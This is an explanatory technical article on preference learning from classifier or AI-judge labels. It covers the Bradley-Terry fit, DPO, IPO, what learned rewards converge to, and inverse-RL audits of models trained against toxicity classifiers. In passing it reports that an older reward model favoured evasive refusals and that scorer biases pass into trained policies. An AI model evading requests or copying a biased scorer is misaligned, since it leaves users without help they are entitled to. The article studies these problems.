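# When preference labels come from a classifier: does the learned reward only copy the classifier?

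## How automated scorers came to produce preference labels

Preference learning is a stage in the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to give answers that people would call helpful, polite or safe. Developers therefore collect comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. They fit a numerical reward to many thousands of these labels, then train the model to write answers that receive a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the labels. In many pipelines another program now supplies them, and the procedure is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

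In such a pipeline, the target is what the developers want the labels to express, usually people's considered judgment. The scorer is the automated system that rates or compares answers in place of those people. The developers fit a scoring function, the learned reward, to the scorer's labels, then train a language model, the policy, to obtain a high learned reward. The labels therefore give the policy information about the target only through the scorer.

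### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt asks for a note to a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The developers sample two answers from the starting policy, a model usually already trained on example conversations. Answer A is a polite request. Answer B makes the same request but also calls the neighbour an idiot. A toxicity classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to count as toxic, gives A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.60, so A is labelled the preferred answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair, which normally doesn't include the two probabilities.

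The usual link between labels and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Under it, the chance that A wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward option to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this relationship with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win.

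Fitting the reward means adjusting a neural network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. For the pair above, the fit raises r(A) and lowers r(B). The change is large if the network currently scores B above A, and very small if it already scores A far above B. The network often starts as a copy of the starting policy with a new last layer that outputs a single number, so it begins with much of what that model has learned about language. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so the labels can determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

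Then the developers train the policy to maximise

average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted the penalty partly because a learned reward is valid only for texts similar to those labeled to train it, and partly because a policy that maximized their reward without the penalty would have written incoherent text.

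The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's and β is 1, the odds of A against B rise about sevenfold. With β at 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 485 million. An error of just 0.5 in the reward difference then shifts the odds by a factor of roughly 150, so mistakes in the learned reward can greatly change the policy trained on it.

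Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular method that needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the best policy. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Developers can therefore substitute the scaled log ratio for the reward and fit the policy directly to the preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implied reward still ranks wrongly. The policy still contains a learned reward, which comes from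 the same labels.

### Three kinds of scorer

A classifier sorts single texts into classes. It computes a score for each text and switches class at a threshold, the decision boundary, for instance from acceptable to toxic at 0.5. If developers use only the class, an acceptable answer is preferred to a toxic one, but two acceptable answers yield no preference label. If they use the score, an answer at 0.10 is preferred to one at 0.20, even though both count as acceptable. Rafailov and colleagues used scores in one of their experiments, where they preferred whichever of two continuations of a film review had the higher probability of positive sentiment. People supplied the classifier's training labels, but they may have answered a different question, such as whether a text is toxic rather than which of two replies is better.

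A reward model fitted to earlier human comparisons gives any answer a score, with no natural threshold. It can serve as the learned reward in the project that fitted it and as the scorer that labels new pairs in a later project. Its human judgments come from the old comparisons, which followed the instructions people had at the time, so they can become outdated. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had comparisons from workers who had picked the more harmless reply, and a reply that refuses to engage is harmless. The team later wanted replies that explain an objection, but thought the reward model fitted to the old comparisons probably still rewarded evasion.

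The most flexible scorer is a prompted language-model judge, a general model that receives the prompt, the answers and written instructions, and outputs a choice or a set of scores. People influence its output by writing the instructions and often a few worked examples, and less visibly through any human feedback used to train it. Changing what the judge looks for requires only editing the instructions, whereas the other two scorers would need new labels.

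### From test instrument to substitute

Automated labels began as a way of testing preference learning. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, using contractors' comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds. They also used a synthetic oracle that always chose the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. Because they knew that reward, they could measure how much of it an agent recovered from comparisons alone. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for text. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon product reviews and used it in place of a person to choose the best of four continuations of a book excerpt. A policy trained with 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

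Both experiments defined the scorer's output as the target, so the scorer could not be wrong. The Ziegler paper also includes an early measurement without that assumption. 77% of the time, people judged continuations from a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to be more positive than those from a policy trained on the classifier. The evaluators came from the same labelling firm as the training labels, which favours the human-trained policy, and Ziegler and colleagues warned about this kind of test. Still, the gap is large for a quality as simple as positive sentiment.

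*Constitutional AI*, a paper from Anthropic, moved automated scoring from testing models to training an assistant. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. For each comparison, they drew one at random and showed it to a language model with the conversation and two replies, marked (A) and (B). They used the probabilities that the model gave to the two letters as fractional labels, which worked much better than rounding them to a win or loss. They made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

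Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the crowdworkers had new instructions to mark down evasive replies, and the human labels dated from before those instructions. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the change in instructions rather than from the machine labelling.

A year later, in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) produced labels for open research that few academic groups could have paid people to produce. They collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 a written guide to what each score meant.

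They then tested a reward model trained only on these scores against four sets of human comparisons. It scored the human favourite higher in 66.8% of cases on average, where guessing would give 50%, so the machine labels carried information about human preferences. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised the figure to 71.0%. The gain came on the three test sets whose training portions had been added. On the fourth, accuracy hardly moved (65.1% to 65.2%).

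### How common machine labels are now, and why

The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preference stage for the version that answers without extended reasoning used 259,922 prompts. A later analysis, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), breaks the pairs down into 125,000 based on choices by GPT-4.1, 125,000 based on a rule, and 10,000 synthetic conversations of several turns. Under the rule, an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model beats one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, regardless of content. No person compared the answers in either of the two large groups. When Ettinger and colleagues first updated the UltraFeedback recipe with a stronger judge and newer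 models to write the answers, they saw no gains and some harm to the resulting model.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In the January 2026 post introducing a new constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the document to make training data for future versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. The scorer is then an earlier version of Claude than the policy being trained.

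Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the check and need no preference labels. For other tasks, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that the predominant method is still human or AI feedback, delivered through a reward model or a judge. Their experiment adds a step in which a large open model scores answers and those scores train smaller judges, which then supply the reward for a policy. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that pipelines increasingly replace human labels with model judgments.

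In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in November 2026, Olmo 3 co-author Lambert (2025) calls AI feedback a default method in the research literature. He also writes that it has not completely replaced human data, and that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. NVIDIA, for example, mixes human data with AI feedback. Closed laboratories publish much less about their recipes, so the balance they use is uncertain.

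The most obvious reason to use automated scorers is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. At those prices, 125,000 labels would cost roughly $125,000 or more from people and under $1,250 from a model. Automated labelling is also faster, and one motive behind *Constitutional AI* was to avoid collecting new human labels every time the developers changed the objective.

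Consistency is a more limited advantage. People often disagree about which answer is better. In the 2019 sentiment experiment, the researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way choices, and with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment questions. An automated judge with fixed instructions varies less but still varies, so Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four answers to an instruction together to keep its standards steady. In one summary comparison by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, depending on its instructions, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

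Figures like these make a judge look as good as another person, but they count disagreements without showing whether they follow a pattern. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. Noise is random error that no feature of the answers predicts, and it tends to average out over many labels. Bias is systematic error that recurs whenever an answer has some feature, such as great length, so more labels from the same scorer only repeat it.

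Xia and colleagues distinguish g, the probability that people prefer the first of two answers, from g̃, the probability that the AI judge picks it. The developers wanted g, but a dataset labelled by the judge contains only samples of g̃. Yet the network they fit to those samples is separate from the judge, has its own learned representation of language, and must assign rewards to answers that the judge never rated. The question is what a reward fitted to the labels can add if the labels are a function of the judge.

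## What a reward fitted to a scorer's labels converges to

Suppose the developers have unlimited data, a network flexible enough to give any answer any reward, and an optimiser that always finds the best fit. More labels or a larger network cannot supply anything the learned reward still lacks under these conditions. The learned reward then depends on how the developers turn the scorer's output into labels, and four ways of doing so lead to four different results.

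All four follow from one piece of algebra. Take a pair of answers, and let q be the share of labels that favour the first one. Let d be the first answer's reward minus the second's, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The fit minimises

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − q, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) equals q. Solving for d gives

d = log(q / (1 − q))

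which is the log-odds of the label. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that no other difference does as well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the version for a whole dataset. They show that the loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences between the label chances in the data and the chances that the reward implies, with more weight on pairs that turn up more often. Fitting therefore pulls the reward towards q, whatever process produced q. The target appears nowhere in the formula.

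In this example, the scorer rates three answers to one prompt, giving A a score of 2, B a score of 1 and C a score of −1. The table lists how often the first answer in each pair wins under three ways of making labels.

| Pair | Label sampled from the score difference | Higher score always wins | Accepted against rejected, threshold at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 100% | no such pair |
| B and C | 88% | 100% | 100% |
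| A and C | 95% | 100% | 100% |

### Labels sampled from the score difference

Suppose the developers draw each label at random, so that A beats B with probability σ(2 − 1), or 0.73. Taking log-odds undoes the logistic function, so the fitted difference between A and B is exactly 1. The 88% for B against C gives a difference of 2, and the 95% for A against C gives 3, the sum of the other two. The learned reward is the scorer's score plus an unknown constant for each prompt, so the rewards for A, B and C might be 2, 1 and −1, or 12, 11 and 9.

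The constant does no harm in training, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. But it makes learned rewards incomparable across prompts. If an answer to one prompt gets a reward of 12 and an answer to another gets 9, the scorer may still have rated the second answer higher.

Sampling isn't necessary, because the loss is linear in q. A fractional label of 0.73 has the same effect as many labels of which 73% favour A. *Constitutional AI* uses fractional labels of this kind.

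How the randomness in the labels depends on the score gap does matter. Suppose A scores above B and B above C, and the higher score wins 90% of the time however large the gap. The log-odds are then 2.2 for each of the three pairs. Rewards cannot match all three, because the differences between A and B and between B and C add up to 4.4, which must also be the difference between A and C. Wills and colleagues call the mismatch around such a triangle its curl, and prove that a reward can reproduce the label probabilities exactly only if the curl is zero for every triangle. Extra capacity does not help, because the reward model still gives each answer a single number. A language-model judge that sees both answers together may have no underlying score, and may even favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

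In such cases the fit converges to the closest set of chances that a reward can express. For the 90% labels, with the three pairs equally common, A's best-fitting reward is 1.63 above B's, and B's is 1.63 above C's. This keeps the scorer's order but makes its gaps of 1 and 2 equal. Pukdee and colleagues tested the general result on synthetic data for 16 items. When a reward could reproduce the label chances, the average error in the fitted chances fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072. When no reward could, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the fitted reward came as close to its theoretical limit as in the first case.

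### When the higher score always wins

Most developers who have a score label the higher-scoring answer as preferred, as Rafailov and colleagues did with their sentiment classifier. In that case q is 1, and its log-odds are infinite. The loss on the pair, log(1 + e^−d), keeps falling as the gap d grows and never reaches a minimum. It is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10.

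Any reward that ranks responses in the same order as the scorer can fit the labels, as long as the gaps between its values can keep growing. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 produce the same labels as scores of 100, 99.9 and 0. Labels with random errors of the right kind reveal more about the scores than labels that always follow them. Logistic noise, for example, reveals the size of reward differences because close calls are mislabeled more often, whereas noiseless comparisons reveal only an order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise.

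In practice, developers stop training at some point, which leaves the reward with definite gaps. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) explains where those gaps come from in linear models, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. When some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent makes the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gets every example right by at least 1.

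A table of three free rewards is a linear model of this kind. The smallest rewards that put A at least 1 above B, and B at least 1 above C, are 1, 0 and −1. After long training, the learned rewards are therefore roughly a growing multiple of 1, 0 and −1. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the gaps between them, and the gaps' relative sizes do not depend on the scorer. The direction in which the rewards grow also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam, which is often used to train neural networks, lead to a different direction. *Position* (2026) reports an extension of the theorem to homogeneous deep networks, whose output scales by a fixed power when every weight is multiplied by the same number. Language models are not exactly homogeneous, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

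An infinite reward gap makes the KL penalty ineffective. The ideal policy weights answers by e^(r/β), so the losing answer gets a probability of zero at every value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that small datasets create the same problem even when preferences are uncertain. If people favour one answer 80% of the time, three labels will be unanimous about half the time, and a pair with only one label will always look certain.

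In their view, standard RLHF avoids the worst of this because developers regularise the separate reward model, so it never fits the labels completely. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks that protection. In one experiment, they compared each pair of three answers once, with consistent results, and trained for 18,000 steps. The DPO policy ended up writing only the top answer, whatever the penalty weight. DPO also drives the probability of any answer that never wins towards zero, and such answers are common in real data because many answers appear only once.

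Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, so raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the chance itself, which cannot exceed 1. In practice, it trains the policy to make the log of its odds for the winner against the loser exceed the starting policy's by 1/(2β), and the loss is the squared distance from that target.

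With two answers, equal starting probabilities and a preference that never varies, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at a β of 1 and 99.3% at a β of 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. So β affects the result again under IPO, but IPO cannot recover information the labels left out. Its reward for an answer is the chance of beating a random answer from the data, counting a draw as half. For A, B and C, that comes to 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so the gaps are again equal.

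It is less clear how much this loss matters in practice. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO, which used only the win-or-lose labels, with a reinforcement-learning method that used the classifier's actual scores. DPO reached higher scores at the same distance from the starting policy, so the order alone was enough to push the policy a long way in the direction the classifier favours.

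### Accepted answers against rejected ones

A developer may use only the classifier's decision and pair an accepted answer with a rejected one. With the threshold at 0, A and B pass and C fails. The possible pairs are A with C and B with C, and the loss is

log(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(C))) + log(1 + e^−(r(B) − r(C)))

The training loss has no term for the difference between A and B. Rewards of 10, 5 and −5 fit about as well as 5, 10 and −5, and either fit keeps improving as the classes move further apart. The scorer rated A above B, but the threshold removed that ranking from the labels before training began.

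The labels determine only the decision boundary, and only within each prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change how well they fit the labels, so the learned reward may separate the classes at 0 on one prompt and at 7 on another. A prompt whose sampled answers all pass yields no pairs, so it provides no information.

The network will give both A and B a reward, so something must determine their order within the class. In the table of free rewards, the maximum-margin solution gives A and B 1/3 each and C −2/3. A network that uses features of the text will usually give A and B different rewards.

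Suppose the reward model has two features, one for the absence of insults and one for brevity, and every training pair compares a short, polite answer with a long, insulting one. The smallest weights that separate the pair by 1 are a half on each feature. The learned reward then ranks short polite answers above long polite ones, although the classifier detects only insults. If the data also contain long polite answers that are preferred to short insulting ones, the smallest sufficient weights are 1 for the absence of insults and 0 for brevity, and the preference for short answers disappears. The ranking inside the accepted class therefore depends on the features, the optimiser and the mix of pairs. It may resemble the scorer's ranking, but the labels give no reason to expect that.

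### A trained policy against its starting policy

In the remaining design, the developers first train a policy against the scorer. Then they sample one answer from the trained policy and one from its starting policy, and record the trained policy's answer as the winner, without using the scorer to label the pair.

It may look as if q must be 1 here as well, but the same answer can come from either policy. Write π(A) for the trained policy's probability of A and π₀(A) for the starting policy's. The pair appears with A as the winner with probability π(A)π₀(B), and with B as the winner with probability π(B)π₀(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the label, and the logarithm of those odds is

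log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))

The fitted reward of an answer is therefore the log ratio of its probabilities as a winner and as a loser, plus a constant for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for any data in which winners and losers come independently from two distributions. They warn that the result can fail when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then not independent.

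If training was ideal, π is π₀ multiplied by e^(s/β) and rescaled to sum to 1, where s is the scorer's score. The log ratio is then s/β minus a constant for the prompt. With equal starting probabilities and a β of 1, the trained policy writes A 70.5% of the time, B 25.9% and C 3.5%. The log ratios are 0.75, −0.25 and −2.25, which equal the scores (2, 1 and −1) minus 1.25. With a β of 0.5, the gaps between the log ratios would double. An auditor who doesn't know β can therefore recover the gaps between scores only up to a scale factor.

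Real training is never ideal, so the fitted reward reflects how training actually changed the probabilities, including changes that the scores do not account for. The reward also ranks answers by how much training raised their probability, which can differ from how likely they are. A stock phrase may remain the trained policy's most common answer and still have a low reward because the starting policy used it even more. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) fitted rewards to pairs of this kind from models trained against toxicity classifiers.

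The formula also covers the Olmo 3 rule that the larger model's answer is always preferred. If the two models answer independently, the ideal reward is the log ratio of the probabilities they assign to an answer. This reward reflects every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to quality.

By the same theorem, a hard threshold loses information about the score that random acceptance can preserve. Suppose the developers accepted each answer with probability σ(s), so that A passed 88% of the time, B 73% and C 27%. An answer's frequency among the winners, divided by its frequency among the losers, would then be proportional to σ(s)/(1 − σ(s)), which equals e^s. The fit would again return the scorer's whole score.

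### Different rewards that explain the same labels

In all four designs, more than one reward fits equally well even with unlimited data, a problem called non-identifiability. Skalse and colleagues consider this ambiguity harmless for a given application if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result there.

By that standard, the constant per prompt is harmless for training a policy. Knowing only the order is enough for a developer who samples several answers and keeps the best one, but not for comparing policies by their average reward. For example, suppose one policy always writes B, and another writes A half the time and C the other half. Under the scorer's own scores, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the first policy is better. Rewards of 10, 1 and −1 for A, B and C keep the same order, but the averages become 1 and 4.5. Labels that record only which score was higher therefore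 can't determine which policy has the higher average under the scorer.

Pairs of accepted and rejected answers leave still more open. They do not even tell a developer which accepted answer to keep.

### When the scorer has the order wrong

Suppose people choose B over A 80% of the time. A reward that matched their judgment would be 1.39 higher for B than for A, but the scorer's score is 1 higher for A.

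When labels are sampled from the scorer's score difference, the fitted gap between A and B converges to that difference. After ten labels, there is still about a 3% chance that B has won more often than A, in which case the fit has the order right by luck. After a hundred labels, that chance is below one in a million. As an estimate of the scorer's difference, the fitted gap has a statistical uncertainty of roughly ±0.44 at a hundred labels and ±0.04 at ten thousand.

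If the answer with the higher score always wins, the fitted gap in favour of A also keeps growing for as long as training continues. Pairs from a trained policy can exaggerate the mistake too. With a β of 0.1, the fitted gap is 10, which corresponds to a 99.995% preference for the answer that most people like less. Only the pairs of accepted and rejected answers contain no information about the order of A and B, so they leave it undetermined.

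Xia and colleagues warn that mixing in a small number of human labels does not generally correct a scorer's bias. In the example, if 10,000 sampled labels from the scorer are pooled with 500 human ones, A still wins about 71% of the time. B would come out ahead only if there were at least 77% as many human labels as scorer labels.

The learned reward copies only the scorer's decision boundary when every pair sets an accepted answer against a rejected one. The other designs recover more of the scorer, either its whole score, its ranking of answers, or its score divided by the penalty weight. None of them recovers anything about the target that the scorer lacks.

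Suppose two companies use the same scorer on the same answers, but one company's users prefer answer A and the other's prefer answer B. Both companies get the same labels, so they fit the same reward. No fitting method can recover the difference between the two groups of users from those labels.

### Assumptions that could fail

The argument is about what the labels contain, and it assumes ideal conditions. In every real project, four of those conditions fail to some degree, and each failure lets something other than the scorer influence the reward.

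**Limited data.** A finite set of labels leaves errors in the fit, which matter most where the scorer rates two responses almost equally. Wills and colleagues show that if the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the reward's accuracy in predicting labels is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Pukdee and colleagues find that the choice of pairs also matters. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback prompts, using another reward model's labels as the ground truth. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after training on a broad set of Reddit comparisons, and 74% to 75% after training on two safety-focused sets, whose pairs had less in common with the test data.

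**Limited capacity.** The reward network may be unable to represent a distinction that the scorer makes. Training then converges to the closest reward the network can represent, which loses some of the scorer's judgments, whether sound or mistaken. A larger network matches the scorer more closely, including its mistakes.

Where the labels leave a choice open, knowledge the reward network inherited from its starting model can decide it. A network trained on accepted and rejected answers might well rank B above A, as people do, even though the scorer gets that pair wrong. The correction would come from the earlier training, since the labels contain no trace of it. Unlimited labels directly comparing A and B would override this knowledge, but a learner can depart from the labels when there are few of them or when the wrong ones fit no simple pattern.

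The theorems guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the scorer only on comparisons that occur in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, of which the data compare only two. Fitting the data fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but a policy that gives the third answer 1% of the time can fit exactly as well as one that gives it 90% of the time. Similarly, if the data compare A with B and C with D but never link the two pairs, adding the same amount to the rewards of both answers in one pair doesn't change the fit. Skalse and colleagues make the point for rewards learned in one environment and used in another. If the two environments have few situations in common, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

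## Reward recovery from models trained against a toxicity classifier

Researchers can directly test how much of a scorer a learned reward recovers. They pick a scorer, train a model against it, fit a reward to pairs of outputs from the trained policy and its starting policy, and compare that reward with the scorer.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for it in 2000, and roboticists have used it to infer what a demonstrator is aiming for. It is attractive for auditing language models because developers rarely publish the rewards they train on, and outsiders would learn a lot if they could infer those rewards from what the models write.

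In each of three linked studies from Imperial College London, researchers treated a toxicity classifier as the true reward, trained small language models against it, and inferred a reward from the trained models.

### A recovered reward that seems to beat the original

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Jagota and colleagues, 2024) started with a toy problem in which the true reward was a short program. The program gave about 0.5 to adjectives on a list of non-toxic words and about −0.5 to those on a toxic list. Before training, 151 of a model's 500 adjectives were on the toxic list, and afterwards none were. The team paired the trained model's non-toxic adjectives with the untrained model's toxic ones and fitted a reward to the pairs. The fitted reward had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.92. Because the word lists had already sorted each pair into an accepted and a rejected answer,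 the pairs could reveal little beyond the boundary between the lists.

The main experiment used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The scorer was a RoBERTa model (a small language model often used for classification) that labels comments as toxic or non-toxic. The team inferred the reward with a max-margin method, which fits a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text by at least a set margin and penalises pairs in the wrong order more heavily. They froze the language model's internal features and fitted one linear layer on them.

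They report that the recovered rewards classify text with 84.15% accuracy for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. In a figure caption, they write that the recovered reward does slightly better than the original. This is possible because the comparison uses human labels rather than the original's own, which the original would match perfectly. The human labels come from a collection of online comments published by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The test set had 500 of these comments, half of them toxic.

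An appendix gives error rates for the same test, which imply lower accuracies than the headline figures and also indicate how well the classifier did. One failed reward labeled all 500 comments non-toxic and agreed with the classifier on 64.2% of them, so the classifier must have labeled 179 toxic. The classifier and the 410M reward disagreed on 140 comments (28%). The human labels matched the reward on 73 of these and the classifier on 67.

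| | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69% | 98% | 83.4% |
| Reward from the 70M model | 50% | 99% | 74.6% |
| Reward from the 410M model | 95% | 74% | 84.6% |

The larger model's reward is ahead of the classifier by six comments out of 500. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time. The smaller model's reward is clearly worse than the classifier.

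The larger model's reward is also much stricter. It wrongly flags 26% of harmless comments, compared with 2% for the classifier. This does little harm to its overall accuracy only because half the test comments are toxic. If one comment in ten were toxic, the same error rates would give the classifier an accuracy of 95% and the reward 76%. In one of the paper's examples, a comment tells a Wikipedia editor to stop changing a page and then insults him. The classifier scores it 1.28, on the non-toxic side. The 410M reward gives it −8.74, but this may reflect the reward's strictness rather than a correction, since the comment still scores −2.27, on the toxic side, with the insult deleted.

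It is also unclear what data the rewards were fitted to. Joselowitz and colleagues describe comparing outputs from the models before and after training, but they also describe drawing toxic and non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500 Jigsaw items, and write that they intended to learn from "perfect demonstrations". If those sentences carried human labels, the reward's information about toxicity came from people, not from the classifier or the trained model. The experiment would then show only that a linear layer on Pythia's features can learn toxicity from human labels, which was not in doubt.

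Training against the classifier barely changed the 410M model, whose chance of writing something toxic fell only from 23.65% to 22.16%. Its outputs therefore held little information about the classifier, so copying is unlikely to explain its reward's high accuracy. However, when the team fitted rewards to pairs from a training run that had left toxicity almost unchanged, the accuracy of the 70M model's reward dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. That reward therefore seems to have depended on how training had changed the model's outputs.

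In the first version of the paper, from 2024, the 70M reward's accuracy ranged from below 30% to above 80% over 30 rounds of fitting with the same settings. The headline figure came from the best round, which an auditor without labels couldn't have identified. The recovered rewards also correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores. The team concluded that correlation is not enough to judge a recovered reward, but the weak correlation is evidence that these rewards did not closely copy the classifier.

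### Inferring a range of rewards

Many rewards can explain the same pairs, so a single fitted reward may look more certain than it is. In *The Alignment Auditor* (ICLR 2026), Bou and colleagues instead infer a probability distribution over rewards. They train a model using the negated toxicity score from s-nlp, a public RoBERTa classifier, as the reward. The original and trained models then each continue the same prompt for about 20 tokens, and the trained model's continuation always counts as the winner.

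Each continuation o is represented by a list of numbers φ(o), the language model's internal features averaged over the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·φ(o), and the weights θ have to be inferred. The prior for every weight is the same bell curve centered on zero, so no feature starts out as more important than another. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between the two rewards, multiplied by a fixed scale, into the probability of the observed win.

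Multiplying the prior by these probabilities for all the pairs gives the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. It has no simple formula, so the team approximates it with an independent bell curve for each weight. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. If the posterior narrows from round to round, fewer rewards remain plausible.

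The method was tested on toxicity and on helpfulness. For helpfulness, the true reward was a public reward model built on GPT-2. F1 in the table combines precision (the share of flagged texts that should be flagged) and recall (the share of texts that should be flagged that were). AUC is the chance that a random good text gets a higher reward than a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| True reward | Language model | Pairwise accuracy | F1 on single texts | AUC on single texts |
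|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.832 |
| Toxicity classifier | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.773 | 0.847 | 0.916 |
| Helpfulness reward model | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.725 | 0.630 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness reward model | Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.729 | 0.645 | 0.70 |

Pairwise accuracy measures how often the recovered reward picks the continuation that the trained model wrote. Even a perfect copy of the scorer would sometimes pick the other one, because the untrained model sometimes writes the higher-scoring text. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C and a β of 1, the scorer's own scores would pick the trained policy's answer in only 83% of pairs with two different answers. A pairwise accuracy of 0.752 is therefore hard to interpret without the classifier's own accuracy on the same pairs. The single-text results are better evidence of recovery. The reward from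 the 8B model separates toxic from non-toxic text much as the classifier does, with an AUC of 0.916. Helpfulness was harder to recover, and the larger model hardly improved on the smaller one.

The posterior's narrowing is limited evidence that the learned reward is accurate. For the 1B model, the log volume of the posterior fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five, while pairwise accuracy went from 0.760 to 0.752. A posterior narrows around whatever reward explains the labels, so if the classifier made a systematic error, the posterior would narrow around a reward that includes it.

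An auditor can use the uncertainty estimates to detect texts unlike those used to fit the reward. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread of plausible rewards distinguished the affected outputs from clean ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity score. In a linear model this is partly built in, because uncertainty about the weights widens the spread more as a text's features move further from the average.

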